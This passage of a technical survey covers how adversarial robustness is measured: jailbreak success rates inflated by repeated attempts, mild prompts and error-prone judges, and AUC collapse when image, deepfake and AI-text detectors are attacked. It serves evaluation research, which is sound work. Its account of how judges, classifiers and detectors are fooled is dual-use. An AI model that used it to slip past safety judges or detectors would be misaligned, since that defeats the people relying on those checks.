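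This does not prove that the two methods are equally good. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the weaker method 392 attempts as well. It can also be fair to give both methods the same total compute instead of the same number of attempts, because an attacker may care more about compute, and many short attempts can use less of it than one long search. A paper that compares methods this way should say so.

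Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repeated attempts alone raise the attack success rate (ASR). Another paper had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. On one language model, the best method had an ASR of 0.88 and most of the others scored below 0.6. The baseline, the original prompts without any jailbreak, got only one attempt each and had an ASR of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the original prompts 50 attempts and set the model to produce more varied responses, the baseline rose to 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but 0.31 was clearly too weak a baseline for methods with 50 attempts.

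The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the choice of prompts. Many of the "harmful" prompts in that comparison were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues went through the ten prompts about political activities, a category in which the original paper reported an ASR of over 0.80 for two models. They found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for one prompt, might break it for seven and would not break it for two. An answer to a harmless question is little evidence about safety. The same objection applies to Chouldechova and colleagues' own baseline of 0.83, which uses the same 160 prompts. Although it is good evidence about the effect of repetition, it is poor evidence about how often the model does harm.

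Comparisons between categories have a related problem. If a model answers 80% of the prompts about politics and 40% of those about crime, the political prompts may simply be milder. The comparison would mean more if the prompts in each category were a sample of what people actually send.

### Errors by the judge

Even with suitable prompts, someone or something has to decide whether a response is harmful. Let a be the true success rate. The judge counts a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures. These are the judge's error rates, not those of the system under attack. The expected ASR is then

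E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, but it makes different kinds of error. The ASR comes out at 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Calculation | Expected ASR |
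|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

System B looks less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this, and neither does equal accuracy.

In practice, the choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding on 24% of prompts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

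If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. It gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B. The researcher has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled responses, which should come from the same system and the same attack. The correction also magnifies noise, so with a denominator of 0.60, a three-point error in the ASR becomes a five-point error in a. If the judge's TPR and FPR are equal, its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

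A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends reporting both this figure and the original when a judge flags too much. But the product is TPR × a, so it removes false successes without restoring those the judge missed. The corrected rates for systems A and B are 0.38 and 0.45, which are both too low and still unequal. The paper acknowledges this limitation for general-purpose language models used as judges, which in its tests mostly erred by missing real successes.

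In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. That result applies to difficult cases, because the researchers saved labour by collecting human labels only for responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. Still, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, which is a reason to distrust automatic verdicts.

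Judge errors inflate ASR more when an attack makes repeated attempts, because each extra response is another chance for a false success. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently of one another. With 392 responses per prompt, the judge would flag at least one response for 98% of prompts, so the ASR would be 98%. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks which sample many responses benefit disproportionately from these false successes.

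### When the true label replaces the judge

Ordinary classifiers mostly avoid the judge problem because the test set contains the true label of each input, and an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from that label. A computer can check this without error if the labels are correct. Two success rates for a detector are still comparable only if the denominator, the budget and the number of attempts match, or if the difference is what the researcher wants to study.

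If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating an identical attempt does not help the attacker, so the formula for k attempts does not apply. Extra attempts help if the attacker makes a new change each time or starts the search from a new random point, or if the defence is randomised. These attempts are rarely independent, since an input that resists one change is more likely to resist the next.

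A random change of the same kind as the attack can serve as a baseline, much as resampling does. Lemeire and colleagues simulated an attack that places four radar reflectors on and around a vehicle, and optimised the reflectors' positions and angles. The average fooling rate was 69.1%. It was 7.4% when the positions and angles were random, except that the reflectors had to face four different directions, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation.

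Comparing a classifier's answer with the original true label can also miscount successful attacks, because an attack may change the right answer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an answer that differs from the true label of the original input and one that differs from the true label of the altered input. The two labels are almost always the same after small changes to an image, but they may differ for text. Changing one word can turn a positive review into a negative one, and a classifier that then labels it negative is correct.

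To measure how much this matters, Lan and colleagues had two language models answer each altered question without seeing the original answer, and counted a success only if both still arrived at that answer. The ASR on the model they had used to build the text attacks fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. The drop varied greatly between tasks. The ASR fell from 98.0% to 20.4% on a task that asks which passage answers a query, and from 95.5% to 77.3% on spotting injected instructions, one of the detection tasks, but stayed at 3.3% on a task that asks which software function to call.

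The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, but they could be too low. If an alteration also fools one of the two checking models, the check discards a real success. With this check, the evaluation of an ordinary classifier also depends on a judge, and the judge's errors affect the result.

The risk that an attack changes an input's true label depends on the detector's positive class. An AI-generated image remains AI-generated however an attacker alters it, but a malicious prompt can be rewritten until it no longer asks for anything harmful. A detector that lets such a prompt through is correct, and counting this as an evasion inflates the ASR.

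### A threshold inside the goal

Some attacks have no natural line between success and failure. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images so that language models would describe a different image, the target. Another language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered image and the target from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5. The rating instructions define a score between 0.5 and 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, so the ASR includes partial matches.

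If sᵢ is the rating for image i and τ is the threshold, the definition is

ASR(τ) = share of images with sᵢ > τ

Nie and colleagues varied the threshold τ from 0.1 to 0.9 for their attack and one competing attack on 19 models. The ASR of both attacks fell as τ rose, and many rates were close to zero at the strictest thresholds. Their attack had the higher ASR over most of the range, so its advantage does not depend on setting τ to 0.5.

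For two other attacks in the same paper, the choice of threshold does matter. Against Claude 4.6, the first has an ASR of 76.7% and an average rating of 0.627, and the second has 76.4% and 0.643. The average rating equals the average of ASR(τ) over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because an image with a rating of 0.6 counts as a success at 60% of those thresholds. The second attack must therefore have the higher ASR at some thresholds, although its ASR is slightly lower at 0.5.

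Human labels can also depend on a threshold. Schwinn and colleagues had people rate responses from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 ("partial compliance") or higher as harmful. When an attack targets a detector, the detector's own threshold determines whether the attack has met its goal.

### Sampling error

An ASR from a limited number of attacks is also subject to chance. If s of n independent attacks succeed, the observed rate is p̂ = s/n, and an approximate 95% interval for the underlying rate is

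p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 30 successes in 100 attacks, this gives 30% ± 9 points, or 21% to 39%. Here n is the denominator of the ASR, so if a classifier gets only 60 of 100 inputs right and the ASR covers only those 60, n is 60.

The approximation fails near 0% and 100%. With no successes in 100 attacks, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the attack could never work. The exact calculation asks how high the true rate p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of 100 failures in a row:

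(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The upper bound is therefore about 3%. For n attacks without a success, it is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a success. If the attacker can retry and each independent attempt has a 3% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works across the whole range:

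(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is 22% to 40% when 30 of 100 attacks succeed, and 0% to 3.7% when none do. The 3.7% upper limit is higher than the rule of three's 3% mainly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

All these formulas assume that attacks are independent. Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack five times per prompt and counted every run as a separate observation, but five runs on one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than runs on five different prompts. With 1,000 prompts and five runs each, n would be 5,000 and the interval around an ASR of 80% would be 79% to 81%. With ten prompts, n would be 50 and the interval would be 67% to 89%, which would probably still be too narrow. Resampling whole prompts,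 with all their runs, gives a more realistic interval.

An interval also applies only to the attack and inputs that the researchers sampled. Writing about judges and prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues point out that more data reduces random variation but not systematic errors. If a judge's errors turn a true rate of 50% into a measured 60%, a larger sample narrows the interval around 60%.

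## Area under the ROC curve after an attack

Post-attack AUC is the probability that a random positive still scores above a random negative once the attacker has finished, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold, but it does depend on which class the attacker changes. If s is the detector's score, x⁺ a positive, x⁻ a negative, and a prime marks an attacked input, then

one-sided AUC = P(s(x⁺′) > s(x⁻)) + ½ P(s(x⁺′) = s(x⁻))

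two-sided AUC = P(s(x⁺′) > s(x⁻′)) + ½ P(s(x⁺′) = s(x⁻′))

The ten inputs with a clean AUC of 0.96 show how much this matters. Suppose the attacker can move any score by up to a fixed amount, though never below 0 or above 1:

| Largest change in a score | Only positives attacked | Only negatives attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

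Here, attacking both classes lowers the AUC as much as attacking one class with twice the perturbation limit. At the same limit, an AUC of 0.3 therefore indicates a less robust detector if the attacker changed only the positives than if the attacker changed both classes.

The two one-sided columns match only because this attacker can move every score equally far. Real detectors can be easier to fool in one direction than the other. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, flipped the lowest-order bit of selected pixels, a change too small to see. Changing 1% of the pixels was enough to get half of the generated images classified as real, but getting half of the real photographs classified as generated took just under 7%.

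### What 0.5 and 0 mean

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, but a detector with that AUC can still be useful. Suppose an attack pushes the scores of half the positives below every negative but leaves the other half above every negative. The AUC is 0.5, yet a threshold just above the highest negative score would catch half of the positives with no false alarms. The ROC curve distinguishes the two cases, because random scores give a diagonal, while this detector's curve goes straight up to a TPR of 0.5 and then runs flat.

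At an AUC of 0, every attacked positive scores below every negative. Reversing the scores would normally give a perfect detector, but here the reversed detector works only on attacked inputs. Suppose the original detector ranks unattacked positives perfectly, and an attacker pushes a share q of the positives below all the negatives. The AUC is then 1 − q, and reversing the scores makes it q. If a tenth of the positives are attacked, reversing the scores lowers the AUC from 0.9 to 0.1.

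A more careful defender might flag very high and very low scores and pass those in the middle. That could work against a one-sided attack that has already happened, because the negatives keep their usual scores. An attacker who knew the rule would stop lowering the positives' scores once they reached a typical benign score.

If the attacker changes examples from both classes, even this rule can fail. Suppose that unattacked positives and attacked negatives all score 0.9, while unattacked negatives and attacked positives all score 0.1. If the attacker changes half of each class, each score is equally common among positives and negatives, so no rule based on the score alone can beat chance.

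An inverted ranking can also leave many decisions correct. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, built detectors that spot adversarial images from the internal activity of an image classifier. When the attacker also altered the activity that the detector uses, AUC fell to 0 in some tests, but accuracy stayed close to 0.5. These detectors mostly gave every image the same label, which is correct for half of a balanced test set.

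### The exact worst case

An attacker can find the lowest achievable AUC by treating each input separately, as with accuracy, even though AUC compares every positive with every negative. A thousand inputs of each class form a million such pairs.

For m positives with scores sᵢ and n negatives with scores tⱼ,

AUC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(sᵢ − tⱼ)

where φ(d) is 1 if d is positive, ½ if d is zero and 0 if d is negative. Since φ never falls as d increases, raising a positive's score can never lower the AUC, and raising a negative's score can never increase it.

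Let sᵢᵐⁱⁿ be the lowest score the attacker can give positive i within the budget, and tⱼᵐᵃˣ the highest score the attacker can give negative j. Whatever the attacker does, sᵢ is at least sᵢᵐⁱⁿ and tⱼ is at most tⱼᵐᵃˣ, so for every pair

φ(sᵢ − tⱼ) ≥ φ(sᵢᵐⁱⁿ − tⱼᵐᵃˣ)

The attacker can reach this floor for all pairs at once by minimising every positive and maximising every negative. Therefore

worst-case AUC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(sᵢᵐⁱⁿ − tⱼᵐᵃˣ)

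This takes m + n searches instead of one joint search over all the pairs. A one-sided attack on the positives needs only m searches because the negatives keep their original scores.

The argument holds for any network architecture, provided that the detector is fixed and scores each input independently, and that each input has its own attack budget. It fails if the attacker has one budget for all the inputs, because a large change to one positive then leaves less for the rest, and how much that change lowers the AUC depends on the negatives' scores. The formula is also exact only if each search finds the true minimum or maximum score. Real attacks may miss it, so a measured AUC is an upper bound on the worst-case AUC.

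Hou and colleagues, who study adversarial training for AUC, seem to contradict this. They write that the search for attacked inputs does not split into one problem per input "in general". But training can't use φ, because φ is a step function and has no useful gradient. It uses a smooth loss ℓ(sᵢ − tⱼ) instead, and whether the search splits depends on that loss.

Their method uses the square loss, ℓ(d) = (1 − d)², and they assume scores between 0 and 1, so d lies between −1 and 1. Over that range the square loss never rises as d increases. As with φ, each pair's loss is therefore largest when the positive's score is as low as possible and the negative's is as high as possible. So for a fixed model, the attacker's problem does separate under their own assumptions.

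Their claim is correct if scores can take any value. The square loss rises again once d exceeds 1, which means that it penalises a positive for beating a negative by too much. Suppose the attacker can give one positive any score from 1 to 3, and two negatives have fixed scores of 0 and 3:

| Positive's score | Loss against the negative at 0 | Loss against the negative at 3 | Total loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
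| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |

The positive's worst score is 3 against one negative and 1 against the other. Adding the worst loss for each pair gives 4 + 9 = 13, but no single score gives a total loss above 9. The AUC doesn't have this problem, because lowering the positive's score never improves its ranking against either negative. Neither does the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), because it always decreases as d increases.

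The pairs do matter when updating the model's weights. Hou and colleagues rewrite the square loss with three extra variables so that it becomes a sum over single inputs, and training then takes much less computation. But their published algorithm already generates each attack from a single input. *Revisiting AUC-Oriented Adversarial Training With Loss-Agnostic Perturbations* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by members of the same group, showed that training with such attacks is equivalent under mild conditions.

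Testers therefore do not need an attack designed specifically to lower AUC. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, rises as a positive example's score falls, so an attack that fully maximises the loss also minimises the score. In Hou and colleagues' small example, accuracy falls while AUC rises. This is possible only because the attack did not push every score as far as it could in the harmful direction.

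### Which attack a ROC curve needs

A score-minimising attack serves every threshold at once. A defender with threshold τ misses a positive if the attacker can push its score below τ, so

worst-case TPR(τ) = share of positives with sᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≥ τ

One set of minimum scores therefore gives the whole curve, and each point on it shows the true and false positive rates that a defender could face at the corresponding threshold.

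A boundary-stopping attack changes a score only until it crosses a particular threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker can lower any of the five positives' scores by up to 0.50. The attacker lowers the positives at 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.49 and stops. The fifth, at 0.35, was already below the threshold. The detector now misses all five positives, but four of them still outrank every negative, so the AUC calculated from these scores is 24/25 = 0.96, the same as before the attack.

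Lowering the threshold to 0.42 would help much less than the curve from those saved scores suggests. The curve shows the detector catching four of the five positives with no false alarms, but an attacker facing that threshold would have kept lowering the scores. With the same limit of 0.50, the attacker can push every positive below 0.42 except the one that started at 0.95, so the true detection rate is one in five. The score-minimising attack gives an AUC of 0.62.

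Rerunning the boundary-stopping attack at every threshold, with the same limit each time, would give the correct curve but take much more work. Carlini and Farid call the need for a hard threshold a drawback of this kind of attack. When they used such an attack, they set the threshold at a 5% false positive rate and reported the detection rate there, which fell to 50% with a very small change and to 0.1% with a change five times as large. For their white-box ROC curves, they used attacks that minimise the score within a fixed limit.

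A milder version of the problem may have affected the results of Hou and colleagues. They trained 18 image classifiers and measured AUC under several attacks, including a 20-step gradient attack and AutoAttack, which is usually the stronger test of accuracy. For 17 of the 18 classifiers, AUC was higher after AutoAttack than after the gradient attack. Most of the gaps are small, but the largest is 0.074 after AutoAttack against 0.006 after the gradient attack. This is probably because AutoAttack searches for misclassifications. Once it has found one for an image, lowering the score further would not improve its result, though it would lower the AUC.

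Calculating a curve from saved scores is less of a problem with a transfer attack. The attacker builds the images without knowing the target's threshold, so the images would be the same whatever threshold the defender chose. The curve is correct for those images, although an attacker with more access might do far more damage.

### AUC results for image detectors

Carlini and Farid published an early demonstration that an attack can make AUC collapse. They attacked a detector of generated images that was trained on images from a single generator but had an AUC of about 0.95 on images from almost all the generators of the time. For their AUC figures, they modified only the generated images, not the real photographs.

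In the white-box setting, flipping the lowest-order bit of 40% of the pixels cut the AUC to 0.27, and allowing flips in every pixel cut it to 0.0005. With an AUC of 0.0005, the detector rates a generated image as more likely to be fake than a real photograph in only about one pair out of 2,000. A single visible patch, the same for every image and covering 1% of it, cut the AUC to about 0.08. For the black-box attack, the researchers trained a smaller detector, attacked it, and tested the resulting images on the target. The target's AUC fell to 0.22, even though the smaller detector was clearly worse than the target before any attack, with an AUC of 0.85.

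RAID, in its version of November 2026, attacks both classes. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 4,800 real images and had four generators each produce a counterpart for every one, which makes 24,000 images. They then attacked every image with three algorithms at three budgets, for a total of 216,000 adversarial images. These images come from attacks on seven detectors at once, and the benchmark is meant for detectors outside that group. To test the seven themselves, the researchers ran separate white-box attacks, as well as transfer attacks built on the other six. With a budget of 16/255, the results were:

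| Attack | Target | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | the seven detectors | 0.00 for five, 0.03 and 0.05 for the others |
| Transfer from the other six | the seven detectors | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Transfer from all seven | four added baselines | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Transfer from all seven | five independently trained detectors | 0.15 to 0.67 |

The four baselines are simple classifiers on top of pretrained vision models, and their clean AUC was only 0.82 to 0.89. Their AUC fell much less than that of the original seven did under transfer. One reason may be that several of the seven are similar. Three use the vision model CLIP and two others are similar convolutional networks, so when one detector is left out, a similar one often remains. The most resistant of the seven, with an AUC of 0.36 after the attack, classifies images using patches of 9 × 9 pixels and is not closely similar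 to any other in the group. But similarity can't fully explain the difference, because the AUC of two of the five independently trained detectors fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34.

Even the AUCs that stayed at 0.65 to 0.75 are weak evidence of how these baselines would do against an attack built on them. Eddoubi and colleagues likewise note that a detector that fails on RAID is not robust, but one that does well may still not be robust.

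RAID also includes a retrained version of the detector that Carlini and Farid attacked. Its AUC under the transfer attack was 0.26, slightly higher than the 0.22 in Carlini and Farid's attack, even though RAID's attacker could change each pixel 16 times as much and altered images of both classes. Carlini and Farid had built their attack on a network from the same family as the target, trained on images from the same generator. A good substitute for the target can apparently make up for a much smaller limit on pixel changes.

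### A success rate made from AUC

Eddoubi and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", which they define as the relative fall in AUC:

ASR = 100 × (clean AUC − AUC after the attack) / clean AUC

An ASR calculated as the relative drop in AUC is not the share of attacks that succeeded. If an attack reduces a detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.5, the level of chance, the ASR is 49%. If the AUC starts at 0.71 and falls to 0.5, the ASR is 30%. An ASR of 100% requires an AUC of 0, which means the ranking is fully inverted.

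The ASR can also be negative. Eddoubi and colleagues took images built to fool the patch-based detector at a budget of 32/255 and tested them on one of the CLIP-based detectors. The CLIP-based detector's AUC was 0.74 and the ASR was −4.5%, which implies a clean AUC of about 0.71, so the attack slightly improved the ranking. This can happen with a transfer attack because a change that lowers a score on one detector may raise it on another. It can't happen with a true worst-case attack, since leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget.

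The negative value does not show that the target is robust, because an attack built on all six other detectors reduced the same target's AUC to 0.01. Random noise of comparable size, tested as a control, had an average ASR of 10% to 16% depending on the budget, compared with 65% to 87% for the optimised transfer attack.

### Guaranteed AUC

A detector with a measured AUC of 0.75 after an attack could have a much lower worst-case AUC that the attack failed to find. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection have developed a way to bound the worst case from below as well. Their detectors flag inputs unlike those a classifier was built for, such as a picture of a chimpanzee given to a classifier whose ten classes include no apes. The score is usually the classifier's lack of confidence. The attacker lowers the score of a positive by altering the unfamiliar input until the classifier is confident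 about it.

These attacks deliberately change only the unfamiliar inputs. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) argue that some changes can make a familiar input so atypical that it would be right to flag it, whereas a tiny change should never make an unfamiliar input count as familiar.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, report two AUCs for each detector. The adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence that their attacks found for each unfamiliar image. The guaranteed AUC uses a mathematical limit that the confidence cannot exceed anywhere within the budget. The worst case lies between them:

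guaranteed AUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ adversarial AUC

The limit comes from interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The method assumes that a and b can reach their extremes independently, but often they can't, because both depend on the same pixels. The intervals are then wider than necessary, and the excess can grow from layer to layer.

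In one test, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar ones came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, and the attacker could change each pixel by 1% of the brightness range:

| Training method | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0.000 |
| Outlier Exposure: low confidence on unrelated images | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
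| ACET: the same idea, but on attacked images | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| GOOD₈₀: low guaranteed limit on 80% of the unrelated images | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD₁₀₀: low guaranteed limit on all of them | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A guaranteed AUC of 0 means only that the calculated lower bound is too loose to rule out an attack that inverts the ranking. For ACET, the worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745. For GOOD₁₀₀, it is known almost exactly, but it is barely better than chance, and the clean AUC has fallen to 0.70.

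The bounds can also show which of two detectors is more robust on these images. GOOD₈₀'s worst-case AUC is at least 0.423 and Outlier Exposure's is at most 0.110, so GOOD₈₀ is better in the worst case, whatever attacks are developed later. The bounds don't show whether GOOD₈₀ or ACET is more robust, although ACET did better against the attacks that the researchers tried. On an easier task, telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an attack budget of 3% of the brightness range, GOOD₁₀₀ had a clean AUC of 0.997 and a guaranteed AUC of 0.981.

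Interval bounds work well only for fairly shallow networks, which limits the classifier's accuracy. Meinke and colleagues get around this by training a small second network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar, and calculating the limit only for that network. They let the combined confidence fall towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes, as this probability falls. If the probability cannot exceed u anywhere within the budget, then

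confidence ≤ u × (K − 1)/K + 1/K

With ten classes and u = 0.2, the confidence stays at or below 0.28 however badly the attacker fools the main classifier. For budgets that limit the Euclidean length of the change, *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) obtains a guarantee by adding random noise to the input and smoothing the classifier's output. Its AUC formula counts ties as 0, so a detector that gives every input the same score would have an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5. When many scores are equal, comparing these AUCs with ones that count ties as half requires some care.

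### The case for AUC, and its cost

The main argument for AUC is that it doesn't depend on a threshold, which may be arbitrary. Sterneck and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another. Its AUC was 0.999, but its accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 0.504, because it gave nearly all the adversarial images very low scores and the clean images even lower ones. A threshold of 0.001 would have made it more than 99% accurate. Judged by accuracy alone, the detector would have seemed useless against the new attack. But the researchers found the better threshold by looking at the scores of attacked images, which a defender may not have.

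Eddoubi and colleagues similarly leave accuracy out of their main attack results because nobody had calibrated the detectors' thresholds for their images. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, also found AUC more stable than rates at a single threshold when they tested individual detectors. But for the complete system they used true and false positive rates at a range of thresholds, since a system in use has to make decisions.

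AUC also doesn't depend on class balance. If a test set contained a hundred copies of every negative, each positive would still score higher than the same share of negatives, so the AUC would not change. A successful attack on rare malicious prompts therefore lowers AUC as much as it would in a balanced test set, but it barely changes accuracy.

The drawback is that each input in a small class has a large effect on the AUC. With m positives and n negatives, moving one positive can change the AUC by up to 1/m, and moving one negative by up to 1/n. Suppose there are one positive and 99 negatives, so the positive is in all 99 pairs. If it starts above every negative and the attacker pushes it below them all, the AUC drops from 1 to 0, while accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Moving a single negative instead could lower the AUC by only about 0.01.

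When the test set has only one positive and the attack makes the detector miss it, AUC can fall sharply, and the detection rate can fall from 1 to 0. The detector has lost its only positive, so the drop in AUC isn't a reason to prefer accuracy. But an AUC based on a handful of positives is a weak estimate of how the detector would rank other positives, even if the test set contains thousands of negatives. AUC also gives weight to false positive rates that no defender would accept, so some researchers report a partial AUC, the area under a limited part of the curve.

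The weight of rare positives matters even more if the attacker has one budget for the whole dataset. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, analyse an attacker whose cost is the average squared distance that the inputs move. In their example, the detector's score is simply the input's position on a line, with the positive at 0.99 and the 99 negatives at 0.01. The cheapest way to destroy the ranking is to bring all 100 inputs together at 0.0198. The positive travels almost the whole distance and the negatives hardly move. If p is the share of positives, the cost is

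p × (1 − p) × (0.99 − 0.01)²

which is about 0.0095 for p = 0.01 and 0.24 for equal classes. So the attack is about 25 times cheaper when positives are this rare. Strictly, the inputs are all tied at that point and the AUC is 0.5 if ties count half, but the slightest further push takes it to 0. Dai and colleagues respond by giving the two classes separate budgets, so that the attacker can no longer pay for a huge change to the few positives with the unused allowance of the many negatives.

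## When the three measures disagree

Attack success rate (ASR), accuracy and AUC can rank two attacks differently by the damage they do, even with only ten scores. For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores five negatives at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and five positives at 0.35, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. It catches every positive except the one at 0.35.

Attack A, the boundary-stopping attack from the previous section, lowers the scores of all four detected positives to 0.49. Attack B lowers the scores of two of them, from 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.01, and fails on the other two. Neither attack changes the negatives. The ASR includes only positives that the detector caught before the attack.

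| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Negatives passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ASR | – | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Accuracy | 9/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |

By both measures, A is the worse attack. For the AUC, count how many of the five negatives each positive outranks:

| Positive's original score | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
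| 0.35 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Attack A left AUC unchanged, while attack B reduced it almost to chance. When a positive drops below the threshold, the detector makes one more error, however far the score falls. The drop in AUC depends on how many negatives the positive falls below. A caused four more errors without misordering any positive-negative pairs, while B caused two more errors and misordered ten pairs.

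An attack can also lower the AUC without changing any decision. The detector already misses the positive at 0.35. If the attacker lowers only that score, to 0.01, accuracy stays at 9/10 and the ASR is zero, but the AUC falls to 20/25 = 0.80.

Which attack is worse in practice depends partly on whether the defender can move the threshold. If the attacker did not adapt, a slightly lower threshold would catch the four positives that attack A leaves at 0.49, but not the two that attack B leaves at 0.01.

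### When every score moves

Attack A leaves the ranking intact because its positives land in an empty part of the scale, but a uniform shift preserves the ranking for any set of scores. Suppose the scores of all positives and negatives fall by 0.46, on a scale that allows scores below zero. The positives are now at −0.11, 0.24, 0.34, 0.44 and 0.49, and the negatives run from −0.41 to −0.06. Their order is the same, so the AUC is still 24/25. But the detector now flags nothing, so the ASR is 100% and accuracy is 5/10, as after attack A.

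If every score rises by 0.46 instead, the detector flags all ten inputs. Accuracy is again 5/10 and the AUC is again 0.96, but the ASR is zero because the detector misses no positives. The five errors are all false alarms, which an ASR for evasion does not count.

An attacker who wants to evade a detector has no reason to lower the scores of negatives. A uniform shift is more likely to come from something that affects all inputs, such as compression. A similar problem arises without any attack when image generators change. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan et al., 2026) found that detectors tend to give images from unfamiliar generators lower scores as a group, so many fall below the standard threshold. Adding one constant to the scores recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the paper's cases, mainly the generated images'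 scores shift, so the AUC can fall too if they move into the range of the real photographs' scores.

Real attacks rarely shift the scores of both classes equally. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text against an attack that inserts invisible, zero-width characters. One detector, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had a clean AUC of 0.752. When only the AI text contained the extra characters, the AUC rose to 0.996, so the attack made AI text easier to distinguish from human text. When the human text also contained them, the AUC was 0.576. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean human text, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human text.

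The insertion raised the scores of both classes, but it raised those of human text more. The average score rose by 2.3 times the original gap between the class averages for human text, and by 1.4 times that gap for AI text. The gap therefore shrank to 1 + 1.4 − 2.3 = 0.1 of its original size. If the test had altered only the AI text, it would have shown neither the lost ranking nor the false alarms, and the detector would have appeared to improve.

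### How far one operating point restricts AUC

These examples raise the question of how much an AUC can differ from what the detector does at its threshold. Suppose the detector has a false positive rate f and a true positive rate t. Pick one positive and one negative at random. Their decisions sometimes settle which of them has the higher score:

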